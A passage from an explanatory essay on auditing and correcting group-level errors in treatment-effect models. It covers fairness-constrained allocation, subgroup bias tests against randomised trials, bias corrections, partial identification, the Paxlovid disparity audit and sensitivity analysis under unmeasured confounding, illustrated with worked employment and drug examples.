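for every weight α between 0 and 1, where W₁ and W₀ are the two groups' average gains. The institution doesn't have to decide in advance how much each group counts, because its fairness measure selects the weight. If the law forbids using the protected attribute, the search covers only rules that ignore it.

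Viviano and Bradic's approach prevents an institution from achieving fairness by helping nobody. If the employment office only had to equalise gains, it could leave the course empty, since both groups would then gain nothing. Under their approach, the office would have to fill the places, so it would give 40 to group A and 60 to group B, and both groups would gain 12 points.

The drawback is that even a large improvement in fairness cannot justify a small loss of efficiency. With 200 places, the only efficient rule is to train everyone, after which 80% of group A and 50% of group B find work. Closing that gap would mean barring group A from a course with 100 empty places, which few people would support. But an institution might reasonably accept a small loss for one group to remove a large disparity, and Bearth and colleagues designed their method to allow this. Viviano and Bradic describe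 their principle as "first do no harm", but it protects only group averages, so individuals within a group can still lose.

He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, study an institution that limits the gap in outcomes between groups. They compare rules that must treat similar people at the same rate in every group with rules that may give one group preferential treatment. Dropping the same-rate requirement can never make the best available rule worse, and in their simulations it helped a great deal when the limit on the gap was tight.

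Suppose the employment office must not let the employment gap exceed the 20 points that exist without the course. If it must train both groups at the same rate, any training widens the gap because group A gains more, so the office can't train anyone and 80 people find work. If it may train the groups at different rates, it can give 40 places to group A and 60 to group B, and 104 people find work. A school-funding policy designed by He and colleagues tended to give more money to areas with more Black families, where they estimated that funding had a larger effect on test scores. That estimate assumes no unmeasured confounding.

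### When a defender of constraints can reject the premise

The objection that everyone could do better depends on whose benefit the institution measures. Frauen and colleagues introduce their lending example with the lender's profit as the outcome, so equal value would mean that the lender earns the same from each group, not that borrowers benefit equally. Bian and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing one outcome for the decision-maker's goal and another for judging fairness. In their analysis of Belgian car insurance, the insurer's goal is revenue, and a customer's welfare is defined as the negative of that revenue. The fairer rule lowered the insurer's revenue, but by that definition customers gained exactly what the insurer lost.

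The theorem also doesn't apply if people disagree about the ranking within a group. An official who prioritizes need and one who prioritizes gain will often rank the same group's members differently, and there may be no single alternative that satisfies both. Someone may also believe that an applicant has a right not to lose a place because of the effect of race on her test score. That person can accept the proof and still reject the alternative, because the proof compares rules only by their results.

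Finally, the recorded outcome may be biased. Suppose the course really adds 30 points in group B too, but the office's records show only 20 because they miss some of the group's jobs. Equal treatment rates then don't reduce the number of people who find work, which is 110 whether the office splits the places evenly or gives them all to group A.

This is a good reply to complaints about the losses from equal treatment, but a weaker reply to the theorem. The theorem requires only that the records rank people correctly within each group and are right about who is worth treating. If the records understate everyone's gain in group B by the same proportion, the ranking within that group doesn't change. A defender of equal treatment therefore has to show that the records also rank people wrongly within a group, or that they show harm where there is benefit. Healthcare costs would rank people wrongly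 if they understated need most for a group's poorest members. Even then, a fairness constraint wouldn't correct that ranking, though a better measure of health might.

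## How can group errors be found before deployment if true effects are never observed?

Nobody can check one person's predicted effect against the truth, but a randomised trial can estimate the average effect in a group, and the true effects are known when outcomes are simulated. An auditor can use both to catch errors before an organisation relies on a model. The auditor should start with the training data, which are easy to inspect and may be enough to show that a group's estimates are close to guesswork.

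### Inspecting the data by group

For each group in the target population, an auditor would want at least these figures:

- Coverage: the share of the group's members whose profiles appear in the training data among both treated and untreated people.
- Numbers: how many members of the group got the treatment and how many didn't.
- Propensity scores: the whole distribution, since an acceptable average can hide many people who had almost no chance of treatment.
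- Effective sample size: the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as the weighted sample.

If person i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the employment office example, 50 of the 1,000 minority jobseekers took the course. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 each had a 10% chance of a place and 40 of them took it, while the other 600 each had a chance of about 1.7% and ten took it. To represent the whole group, each of the 40 has to stand for 10 people and each of the ten for 60. The effective sample size is then 1,000²/40,000, or 25, and the standard error of the group's estimated effect is about 10 percentage points, compared with 7.3 if everyone had the same chance.

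These figures measure imprecision, so a badly confounded group, such as group B in the drug example, can pass all of them.

The EU's AI Act will make part of this inspection compulsory. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Providers must look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act to prevent and reduce them. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 10 sets no numerical standard, so a provider could argue that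 the employment office's records are representative because they include the right share of minority jobseekers, even though only 50 of those jobseekers took the course.

### Groups that nobody thought to list

An auditor who compares women with men may not notice that the data provide little information about, for example, married people with higher earnings. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* introduced TRACE, a tool that searches for such subgroups, in November 2026. It is designed for extending the results of randomised trials to a wider target population when the outcome is the time until an event, such as finding a job.

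TRACE uses a formula for the variance of the extended estimate. Two quantities in the formula can grow without limit: how much more common a profile is in the target population than in the trial, and the inverse of the probability that a participant with that profile stayed in the study. TRACE finds the subgroups that add most to the variance and then tests what would reduce it. If leaving a subgroup out of the target population would reduce the variance, the trial sampled too few people like them. If assuming that nobody dropped out in a certain month would reduce it, the problem is loss to follow-up. A few participants with a rare profile are enough if people with that profile all have similar outcomes.

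The researchers applied TRACE to an American trial that offered federal job training to some eligible adults and denied it to others. The results, extended to all eligible adults in the country, suggested that training raised the chance of finding work within 24 months by 2.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.5 to 15.9. According to TRACE, most of this imprecision came from sampling. The trial had recruited mainly very poor people, so it included few married people earning over about \$8,900 or unmarried people earning over \$14,000. Loss to follow-up mattered in only 98 of about 249,000 monthly records, many of them in month 21 among people aged 24 to 42 with very low earnings.

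Leaving out the poorly represented subgroups removed 46% of the target population. For the rest, the estimate was 3.4 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 8.6. That interval is 60% narrower, but it still includes zero and applies to a different population. It also does not account for the researchers' use of the same data to choose that population.

An auditor would have to adapt TRACE for observational training data. Unlike trial data, past records can also lack overlap, which further reduces precision. TRACE splits the data on whichever characteristics separate it best, so the auditor still has to count how many members of each protected group fall into the part it excludes. TRACE measures only precision, so it would not flag a large group whose estimate is precise but confounded.

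### Comparing the records with a trial

If a trial of the same treatment exists, an auditor can compare its results with estimates from the observational data. Comparing only the overall averages can miss a bias that raises the estimate in one group and lowers it in another. Testing many groups separately produces false alarms, and with enough data, a test for exact agreement will reject almost any real study.

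De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, designed a test that avoids these problems. The auditor chooses a tolerance, δ, and the test asks whether

$$|\tau_{\text{records}}(x) - \tau_{\text{trial}}(x)| \le \delta$$

for every profile x that the trial covers. The test works in four steps:

1. For each trial participant, compute a crude estimate of the effect. If half of the participants got the treatment, this is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. It is far off for any individual but correct on average.
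2. Subtract the effect that the observational data predict for someone with that profile.
3. Check whether the remainders of similar people tend to lean the same way, which would indicate bias.
4. Search for a pattern of biases, none larger than δ, that would explain the leaning. If no such pattern fits, reject the claim that every bias is within the tolerance.

The auditor can then raise δ until the test no longer rejects. That value of δ is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the largest bias for any profile. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compare this bound with a critical value, such as the bias that would cancel the estimated benefit in a group of interest, and discard the observational study if the bound is higher.

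They tried the test on data from an email marketing experiment, to which they added biases in 12 subgroups that roughly cancelled out overall. The largest bias was \$60 and affected 12% of customers. The test detected biases close to that size, which a comparison of averages would have missed. Biases that large are fairly easy to detect, since \$60 was about twice the average effect in the data.

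De Bartolomeis and colleagues take their real example from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial and an observational study of hormone therapy after menopause. In 2002 the trial's average result suggested that the therapy increased heart disease, and prescriptions fell around the world. Most of the heart problems in the trial occurred in older women. According to current guidelines, the therapy lowers the risk for women who are under 60 and within ten years of menopause. The observational study had suggested a benefit for these women, so the researchers asked whether bias could account for that apparent benefit.

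They used 16,608 women from the trial and 33,511 from the observational study. The lower bound on the largest bias was 0.25, below the critical value of 0.32, so they did not discard the observational study. A test of averages alone gave a bound of only 0.11, and tests with no tolerance for bias rejected the study. Only the comparison between 0.25 and 0.32 is informative. The values can't be plain differences in risk, because a benefit of 0.32 would mean preventing heart disease in 32 of every 100 younger women, among whom it was rare.

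This result agrees with current medical opinion, but it is weak evidence that the estimate for younger women was sound. The largest bias is at least 0.25 but could easily be above 0.32, and it might be in a different group of women. A lower bound can justify rejecting a study but can't show that it is accurate.

The test's results also depend on which characteristics the auditor includes. In this analysis, the test checked for bias only by age and time since menopause, so a bias that affected only Black women would have been averaged with everyone else's results. An auditor who is concerned about race has to include it, but should add few other characteristics. In the marketing data, the test was most powerful when it used only the three characteristics that defined the biased subgroups, and adding irrelevant ones weakened it. The test also estimates the bias in each subgroup, which the auditor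 can use to decide where to look next.

The test can reject even when the records are not confounded, because it also assumes that people with the same profile would respond the same way in the trial and in ordinary practice. That assumption would be false if, for example, trial staff made sure that patients took their pills.

### Comparing the model's predictions with a trial

An auditor can also test the finished model directly, even if its workings are secret. Persson and colleagues define a group's bias as the model's average predicted effect minus the group's effect in a randomised experiment:

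$$\hat{B}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \hat{\tau}(x_i) \;-\; \left(\bar{Y}_{g,\,\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{g,\,\text{untreated}}\right).$$

Dividing the estimated gap by its standard error gives a test statistic. If it is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The same approach can test whether one group's bias differs from everyone else's.

In one version of the employment office example, the course adds 10 points in the minority, but a model that pools the groups predicts an average gain of 3.9 for them. If a trial with 1,000 minority jobseekers, half of whom take the course, finds a gain of exactly 10 points, the estimated bias is −6.1 points with a standard error of 3.2. The test statistic is −1.9, so the office narrowly fails to detect an error that leads it to refuse the whole group.

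A trial of that size would miss an error of 6.1 points about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time would take about 2,100 minority participants, or about 3,600 if the auditor tests ten groups and adjusts for the number of tests. An audit should therefore report the confidence interval, which in this example runs from about −12 to 0 points and does not show that the model is accurate.

Persson and colleagues applied the test at Booking.com, a travel platform that had offered some users a free benefit to encourage them to complete a hotel booking. The experiment ran from January to March 2020, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The model was trained on data from the same experiment run a year earlier. The groups were countries of origin with at least 10,000 sessions.

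The model's average predictions varied much less between countries than the experimental effects did. The five countries that supplied over 75% of the data all had estimated biases within one standard deviation of zero, using the standard deviation of experimental effects between countries. Among the countries with the least data, estimated biases ranged from −2 to more than +4 standard deviations.

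This is good evidence that pooling hurts small groups in practice, because the model was trained on randomised data, so confounding can't explain the pattern. But some of the largest gaps will be due to chance, since the experimental effects are also noisier in small countries. The start of the pandemic may also have changed how travellers responded.

### Correcting the errors that the test finds

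Subtracting each group's estimated bias from its predictions would remove the bias on average, but in small groups it would also add a lot of noise. Persson and colleagues instead subtract γB̂, where

$$\gamma = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + SE^2}$$

and b is the true bias. This value of γ minimises the expected squared error that remains. The true bias is unknown, so the auditor has to estimate γ from the experiment. In the employment office example, using −6.1 as the bias gives a γ of 0.79. The correction adds 4.8 points to every prediction in the minority, and the average rises from 3.9 to 8.7, which is above the office's threshold of 5.

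The paper also considers correcting the bias fully if it is statistically significant and otherwise leaving the predictions alone. Under that rule, the office would change nothing and continue to refuse the minority. The choice of rule can matter a great deal when the group is small.

At Booking.com, every version of the correction cut the largest overestimate from more than four standard deviations to just over one. Subtracting the full estimated bias made the largest underestimate worse by almost one standard deviation, but the more cautious versions did not. These results come from data that wasn't used to calculate the corrections. An auditor should also test on separate data, because a correction tends to look good on the data used to calculate it.

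Removing a model's average bias for a group can make decisions worse. Suppose half of a group would gain 2 points from treatment and the other half 18, while the model predicts 2 and 6. If people are treated when their predicted gain is above 5, every decision is correct, although the model understates the group's average gain by 6 points. Adding 6 points to every prediction corrects the average, but the people who would gain only 2 points are now predicted to gain 8 and get treated.

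Something similar seems to have happened when Persson and colleagues tested the correction on 14 million observations from the advertising company Criteo. They divided users into five groups by how likely they were to buy without seeing an advert, and simulated the profit from targeting. Subtracting the full bias reduced profit the most. Correcting only the significant biases caused no significant loss, and the two versions that shrink the correction gave mixed results. The groups were not demographic and the costs were invented, so the experiment is better evidence of how the correction works than of its effect on fairness.

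The correction never changes the ranking of people within a group. It is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off, so an organisation that can't use the protected attribute in its decisions can't use the correction either.

### Do correct estimates average to the group's effect?

Persson and colleagues claim that CATE predictions generally don't average to the group's effect, even if the model is correctly specified and the data come from an experiment. This is true in some situations, but the claim is too broad.

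When effects are differences and the model's inputs include group membership, the true CATEs always average to the GATE:

$$E[\tau(X, G) \mid G = g] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid G = g].$$

This also holds without group membership if people with the same profile have the same average effect whichever group they belong to.

It can fail when the effect depends on group membership but the inputs omit it. In the earlier example, the effect is 2 points in the majority and 10 in the minority. If the two groups have identical profiles, the correct CATE without group membership as an input is 2.8 points for both groups.

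It can also fail when effects are measured as ratios, as is common in medicine and marketing. Suppose that without treatment, half of a group have a 10% chance of getting a job and the other half have a 30% chance. If treatment triples the lower chance and leaves the higher one unchanged, the average ratio is 2, but the group's employment rate rises only from 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5. To get the group's ratio, the auditor has to weight each person's ratio by their chance without treatment. The unweighted average can also be too low, although Persson and colleagues wrongly state that it can't. If treatment instead triples the higher chance and leaves the lower one unchanged, the unweighted average is still 2, but the group's ratio is 2.5.

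With a regularised model, a mismatch between the average of a group's estimates and the group's effect can mean that the estimates are wrong, usually because the model has pulled a small group towards the majority. The simulation doesn't clearly separate this error from other causes of a mismatch. In one part, the researchers added a bias to each group's predictions by hand, so finding that bias again proves nothing. They also tested standard methods, but trained them on only 250 people.

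The test is still valid because it measures the gap between the prediction and the group's effect, whatever the cause. But the right remedy depends on the cause, since adding group membership to the inputs can help only if it was missing.

### Testing groups that the model itself identifies

*Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (Wilson, 2026) describes how to test an effect model, which marketers call an "uplift model", without choosing the groups in advance. The analyst divides the data from a randomised experiment in half. She uses one half to train the model and to summarise its predictions with a short decision tree, which sorts people into subgroups. On the other half, she tests whether the average effect in each subgroup is above or below a threshold and whether the effects on the two sides of each split in the tree differ.

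Running many tests would normally produce many false findings. Wilson limits the chance of making even one false claim to, say, 5%, by letting later tests reuse the error allowance from tests that find an effect. If the analyst uses half of her allowance each time, she tests the overall effect at the 2.5% level. If she finds an effect, she keeps the full 5% for later tests; otherwise, she has 2.5% left. When a test finds no effect in a subgroup, she can still report a limit on how harmful the treatment might be there.

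The most useful audit result would be a subgroup that the organisation would refuse under the model's recommendations but that demonstrably gains more than the threshold. However, the tree is built from the model's own predictions. If the model has shrunk a real difference between women and men to almost nothing, the tree is unlikely to split by sex, so the auditor should also test the protected groups.

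### When the trial left the group out

A trial can't reveal errors in a group that it didn't enrol. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that bias could be arbitrarily large outside the trial's coverage. In the drug example, if a trial enrolled only patients from group A, its result would match the model's prediction and the audit would find no bias, but the model would still wrongly predict that the drug harms group B. A model's accuracy in one group is weak evidence of its accuracy in another if doctors selected patients differently in each.

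A small sample from the missing group doesn't help much. With 100 participants, half of them treated, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome, so a model that understated the group's gain by 15 points would pass the test about two times in three. Persson and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which African Americans were underrepresented despite their higher risk. A model trained on such a trial would tend to pull their estimated benefit towards the overall average.

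The best remedy is to experiment in the missing group. An office that has more applicants than places could allocate some places by lottery and record what happens to everyone who entered. Without an experiment, an auditor can still compare the model's average prediction with a doubly robust estimate of the group's effect from the same records. This comparison can detect a model that has shrunk the group's effect too far, but not unmeasured confounding, because both numbers would contain the same error.

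### Testing on simulated outcomes

A semi-synthetic test uses real people's characteristics, but the researcher simulates their outcomes and often their treatment. The researcher therefore knows every true effect and can see how a particular bias affects a model's estimates.

In *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, Yang, Liu and Huang (2026) took the characteristics of 64,000 customers from the email experiment that De Bartolomeis and colleagues also used. They tested nine models while varying the strength of four problems: treatment that depended on customers' characteristics, spillovers between similar customers, errors in the recorded characteristics, and missing characteristics.

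Models that estimated effects accurately were not always good at choosing whom to treat. When treatment depended strongly on customers' characteristics and 30% of customers were targeted, the model with the smallest error (1.7) chose customers who gained an average of 1.6, the lowest gain among the nine models. The model with the largest error (3.0) chose customers who gained an average of 2.7, the highest. An auditor therefore has to test the decisions a model leads to as well as its estimates.

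The usual ways of comparing models also became less reliable. One common score is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people among those the model ranks highest. The table shows how closely the rankings of the nine models by three such scores matched the ranking by true performance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The columns show how strongly treatment depended on customers' characteristics.

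| Score, with 30% targeted | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outcomes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Area under the uplift curve | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Yang and colleagues describe the first two scores as robust, which overstates the reliability of the difference in outcomes. Its correlation fell to −0.17 in the strong setting when 70% of customers were targeted, so an organisation that used it to choose a model could easily have picked one of the worst.

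Their test of unmeasured confounding actually measures the effect of missing information, not confounding. They hid up to half of the customers' characteristics, which reduced the average gain among the customers chosen by the T-learner from 2.9 to 2.2. But every customer had a 50% chance of treatment, so the hidden characteristics could not have influenced who got it.

The study reports its main results for all customers together, so an auditor interested in fairness would have to design a different test. One approach is:

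1. Keep everyone's real characteristics, group and treatment.
2. Choose an effect for each group, such as 2 points in the majority and 10 in the minority, and simulate the outcomes.
3. Train the model as the organisation would, then compare its average prediction and its decisions in each group with the true effects.
4. Repeat the test with equal effects, to see whether the model invents a difference between the groups.
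5. Add a hidden factor that influenced treatment in only one group, and see how strong it must be to change the decisions.

The test's design determines which errors it can find. The simulation by Madras and colleagues, for example, couldn't have exposed a model that misses racial differences in the effect, because the simulated effect didn't differ by race. The auditor also chooses how strong the hidden factor is, and the records can't show whether that choice is realistic. She needs a sensitivity analysis to judge how much confounding a conclusion could withstand.

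## What can an audit show when an important factor was never recorded?

Even if the records omit a factor that influenced both treatment and outcomes, an audit can use the data and some stated assumptions to narrow the answer to a range of possible values, which statisticians call partial identification. Sometimes the range is enough to show that one group got less help.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die without treatment. Doctors treated 50 of the 100, for reasons that the records don't show. At most ten of those 50 would have survived without treatment, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who would have died. The treatment rate among patients who would otherwise die is therefore between 44% and 56%.

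Suppose a second group has the same risk, but doctors treated only 30 of its 100 patients. They treated between 20 and 30 of the 90, or 22% to 33%. This range doesn't overlap with the first group's, so the second group was worse off whichever patients the doctors chose. If they had treated 45, the range would be 39% to 50%, which overlaps with the first group's, and the audit couldn't show whether there was a disparity.

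Recorded characteristics can greatly narrow a range. If 30 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treated 30, they might have treated all of those who would die or none of them. But suppose the records include age, and 27 of the 30 older patients would die without treatment and doctors treated 27 of the 30. Among the 70 younger patients, 3 would die and doctors treated 3. Only 3 older patients went untreated, so doctors must have treated at least 24 of the 27 older patients who would die. That is at least 80% of the 30 patients who would die overall.

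### Data from before the treatment existed

The example assumes the auditor knows how many patients would die untreated. Byun and colleagues estimate this from records made before the treatment became available, when every outcome was Y(0). They use the earlier patients to model the risk of death and the later ones to model the chance of treatment. They don't need the later patients' outcomes, so an audit can start soon after a treatment is introduced.

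This requires two assumptions that link the periods. People with the same recorded characteristics must have the same risk without treatment in both periods. Within each group, the people who would fare badly must also have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.

The ranges are often too wide to be useful, so the researchers add a limit, γ, on how far treatment could depend on unrecorded need:

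$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=0,\, X)}{P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=1,\, X)} \le \gamma.$$

The ratio compares patients with the same recorded characteristics. Its numerator is the chance of treatment for those who would survive without it, and its denominator is the chance for those who would die. If γ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. For a profile with a treatment rate of p and a risk of death of r, the limit implies

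$$\frac{p}{r + \gamma(1-r)} \;\le\; \text{treatment rate among those who would die} \;\le\; \frac{p}{r + (1-r)/\gamma}.$$

When few people would die, this range runs roughly from p/γ to p × γ.

### The Paxlovid audit

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using an American cohort of 18.4 million patients. About 165,000 met their criteria, which included being eligible for the drug.

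| Group | Treated once Paxlovid was available | Died, before it was available |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black patients | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian patients | 15.7% | 1.0% |

With no limit on confounding, the bounds are useless because so few patients would have died untreated that the data allow for doctors having treated all of them or none. With a limit γ on confounding, Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get Paxlovid than their White counterparts for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than their Asian counterparts for any γ up to 1.21.

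To judge whether a γ of 1.11 is large, the researchers treated diabetes as if it had not been recorded. Among otherwise similar patients, diabetes changed the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. The researchers concluded that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparity.

The margin over 1.09 is small for the comparison with White patients, and diabetes is a weak benchmark. Everyone in the analysis was already eligible for a drug meant for high-risk patients, so a diabetes diagnosis may have had little further influence on doctors. The analysis adjusted for only seven characteristics: age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung or circulatory conditions. It did not adjust for vaccination or symptom severity, either of which could plausibly have mattered more than diabetes.

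In another respect, the finding is more robust than 1.11 suggests. The gap would disappear only if doctors had favoured the sickest Black patients, in ways the records don't show, while passing over the sickest White patients. If they had favoured the sickest equally in both groups, the gap would remain.

New variants and vaccination changed the risk of dying from COVID-19, which casts doubt on the assumption of stable risk. A change in the overall death rate would hardly matter, because r is so small that it barely affects the bounds, but a change in which patients were likely to die could matter more.

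This is good evidence that eligible Black patients got Paxlovid less often than similar White patients, and moderate evidence of the same gap among those who would have died without it. It doesn't show whether the cause was access, doctors' choices or patients' decisions.

The study audits records of past allocation, the kind of data an effect model would learn from. These records would give the model fewer treated Black patients, but the unequal treatment rates alone wouldn't confound its estimates for them.

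### A range for the treatment effect

An auditor can also calculate a range for the CATE. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2018) assumes a limit, Γ, on how much hidden factors could change the odds of treatment. The odds are the chance of getting treatment divided by the chance of not getting it. Suppose a patient's recorded characteristics imply a 20% chance of treatment, or odds of 1 to 4. If Γ is 2, her true odds could be as low as 1 to 8 or as high as 1 to 2, which is a chance of 11% to 33%.

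Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, explain how to get the narrowest range that a given Γ allows. The average outcome with treatment combines treated people, whose outcomes are in the records, and untreated people, whose outcomes with treatment are unknown:

$$E[Y(1) \mid x] = e(x)\,p_1 + (1 - e(x))\,q_1.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, p₁ is the recovery rate among treated people and q₁ is the rate untreated people would have had with treatment. Their result then reduces to

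$$\max\!\left(\frac{p_1}{\Gamma},\; 1 - \Gamma(1-p_1)\right) \le q_1 \le \min\!\left(\Gamma p_1,\; 1 - \frac{1-p_1}{\Gamma}\right).$$

In the drug example, a third of group B got the drug and 44% of them recovered, compared with 58% of the rest. If Γ is 2, between 22% and 72% of the untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, so the recovery rate if everyone in group B took it is between 29% and 63%. The same calculation gives 48% to 65% if no one took it. The effect is therefore between −36 and +14 percentage points, a range that includes the true gain of 10.

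The original method of Kallus and colleagues gives valid ranges. Oprescu and colleagues point out that these ranges are usually wider than necessary because the method uses only some of the constraints that Γ implies. But the method can report ranges by one characteristic while adjusting for all the others, as a fairness audit needs.

Kallus and colleagues used this method to study hormone therapy by age in the Women's Health Initiative. In the observational records, the therapy appeared to lower blood pressure in women aged 62 to 73, whereas the trial showed no significant effect above age 67. With a Γ of 1.22, the range of possible effects included zero for nearly every woman. Leaving out any one recorded characteristic changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.17, so an unrecorded characteristic with a slightly stronger influence could have produced the apparent benefit.

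Some findings are much more robust. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, describes a comparison of heavy smokers with similar non-smokers. It would still be evidence that smoking causes lung cancer if a hidden factor multiplied the odds of smoking by five. (Small's version of Γ compares two matched people, so the figures aren't strictly on the same scale.)

These ranges account for confounding but not for a shortage of data. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ranges can become nonsensical for people unlike anyone in the records. Its method trains a model to produce many plausible estimates of the effect and widens the range where those estimates disagree. Ranges for a small or rarely treated group need to account for both confounding and scarce data.

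A newer method, from *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026), does not require choosing Γ. It uses only the propensity score to bound how far the recorded outcomes of treated people could differ from the outcomes if everyone were treated. If 90% of people with some profile got the treatment, outcomes under treatment are missing for only 10% of them, but if 5% got it, they are missing for 95%. The bounds are therefore least informative about treatment in groups that rarely received it.

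The method seems to need some limit on the size of outcomes, although Jung and Kang present it as needing none. Without a limit, a few unseen people with enormous outcomes could raise the average without bound. For yes-or-no outcomes, the propensity score alone can never show that a treatment helps, because without further assumptions the possible effects always span 100 percentage points and include zero.

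### When confounding is stronger in one group

Most sensitivity analyses use the same Γ for everyone. The table applies the formula above to both groups in the drug example, where the true gain is 10 points and the hospital requires at least 5.

| Γ | Possible effect, group A | Possible effect, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −14 |
| 1.1 | 6 to 14 | −18 to −10 |
| 1.4 | −5 to 23 | −26 to 2 |
| 2 | −18 to 33 | −36 to 14 |
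| 7 | −37 to 49 | −51 to 35 |

If the hospital assumes a Γ of 1.1 for everyone, it will treat group A but not group B, and the sensitivity analysis will seem to support both decisions. At 1.4, the hospital becomes unsure whether to treat group A, whose records are sound, but remains sure that the drug isn't worth giving to group B.

The correct value of Γ is 1 for group A and 7 for group B. In group B, severe cases had a 60% chance of getting the drug and mild cases about 7%, so severity raised the odds of getting it threefold for some patients and cut them sevenfold for others. Using 7 for everyone would be enough for group B but would discard a sound conclusion about group A. Because the calculation treats each profile separately, the hospital can use a different Γ for each group.

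Small warns that searching for the subgroup with the most robust effect can lead an analyst to the subgroup with the most confounding. In an American health survey, people with black hair had higher blood pressure than others of the same age and sex. Hair colour presumably has no effect on blood pressure, and race explains the difference. Because the racial difference in blood pressure is larger among older people, analysing younger and older people separately made the false finding look more robust, raising the Γ it could withstand from 1.62 to 1.71.

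*Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) argues that when a study has several outcomes, different hidden factors may affect each one, so a single parameter can misrepresent how fragile a conclusion is. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) replaces the usual limit with the share of people whose treatment was confounded. An auditor could vary that share by group too.

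Other studies directly examine the difference between groups. *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions* (2020) found no difference in the letters' effect between applicants from underrepresented minorities and other applicants. Its sensitivity analysis showed that a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong and imbalanced to mask a substantial difference. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) varies how much more common a hidden factor is assumed to be among Black women than among White men. For comparison, it uses recorded factors, for which that difference ranged from −16 to +20 percentage points.

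If each group has its own limit, the Paxlovid comparison depends roughly on the product of the two groups' γ, because so few patients would have died. The disparity would hold up to a product of about 1.23 (1.11 × 1.11). It would therefore hold for a γ of up to about 1.23 among Black patients if γ were 1 for White patients, but only up to about 1.03 if γ were 1.2 for White patients.

How people got the treatment is often the best clue to the right Γ for a group. Small discusses a malaria programme in Nigeria that treated whole villages, so any bias in choosing the villages probably affected young and old alike. If doctors instead chose patients one by one, and one group had worse access to specialists, we would not have that reason to assume equal confounding across groups.

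### When the range includes the threshold

Kallus and colleagues propose treating people when the whole range favours treatment, not treating them when the whole range favours no treatment, and otherwise using a default, such as not treating. If Γ is large enough, this rule is never worse on average than the default. In a simulation with strong confounding, it scored 1.63, compared with 1.36 for a rule based on the ordinary estimate and 1.68 for the best possible rule. Setting Γ too low reduced the score to 1.51. In a version with weaker confounding, setting Γ too high lowered the score very little.

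This rule can be unfair because it defaults to past practice. If an institution has always passed over a group, "no worse than before" means continuing to pass it over. The rule also falls back on the default most often for the groups with the widest ranges, which tend to be the ones that institutions rarely treated.

Jesson and colleagues suggest deferring uncertain cases, which could mean asking an expert, using a safe default treatment, collecting data on similar people or recording more about each person. Asking an expert makes sense if she can see what the records omit, as when a doctor assesses severity at the bedside. It helps less if the expert's own past decisions caused the problem.

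Oprescu and colleagues tested deferral on partly simulated data about infants, recommending an option only if the range of possible effects excluded zero. They measured mistakes among the infants who got a recommendation. A model can do well on that measure by deferring nearly everyone in one group, so an audit should also report how often the model defers in each group and what happens to the people it defers.

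Treating despite the uncertainty can be reasonable if the possible harm is small and the possible benefit is large. But comparing worst cases can repeat the original error, because confounding also shifts the range of possible effects. With a Γ of 7, the drug's effect in group B is between −51 and 35 points. Treating could therefore fall short of the 5-point threshold by up to 56 points, while refusing could forgo up to 30 points above it. A hospital that chose the option with the smaller worst-case loss would refuse to treat, although the drug works.

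A range that includes the threshold can still rule out some policies. Small describes an analysis of the malaria programme that compared six rules, ranging from treating nobody to treating everyone, with the youngest treated first. Assuming no hidden confounding, the best rule could be to treat the youngest 60%, the youngest 80% or everyone. If a hidden factor could double the odds of treatment, the only other rule that could be best was treating the youngest 40%, so treating nobody was still ruled out.

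If the remaining options differ in who gets help, a randomised trial in the affected group is the best way to choose between them. In group B, a trial with about 140 patients would have an 80% chance of showing that the estimate of −14 was wrong. Showing that the gain exceeds the hospital's threshold of 5 points would take about 3,000 patients. The hospital could run the small trial first and, if the result contradicts the records, stop using the model to refuse help to group B while it gathers more evidence.

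## How can the estimates be repaired?

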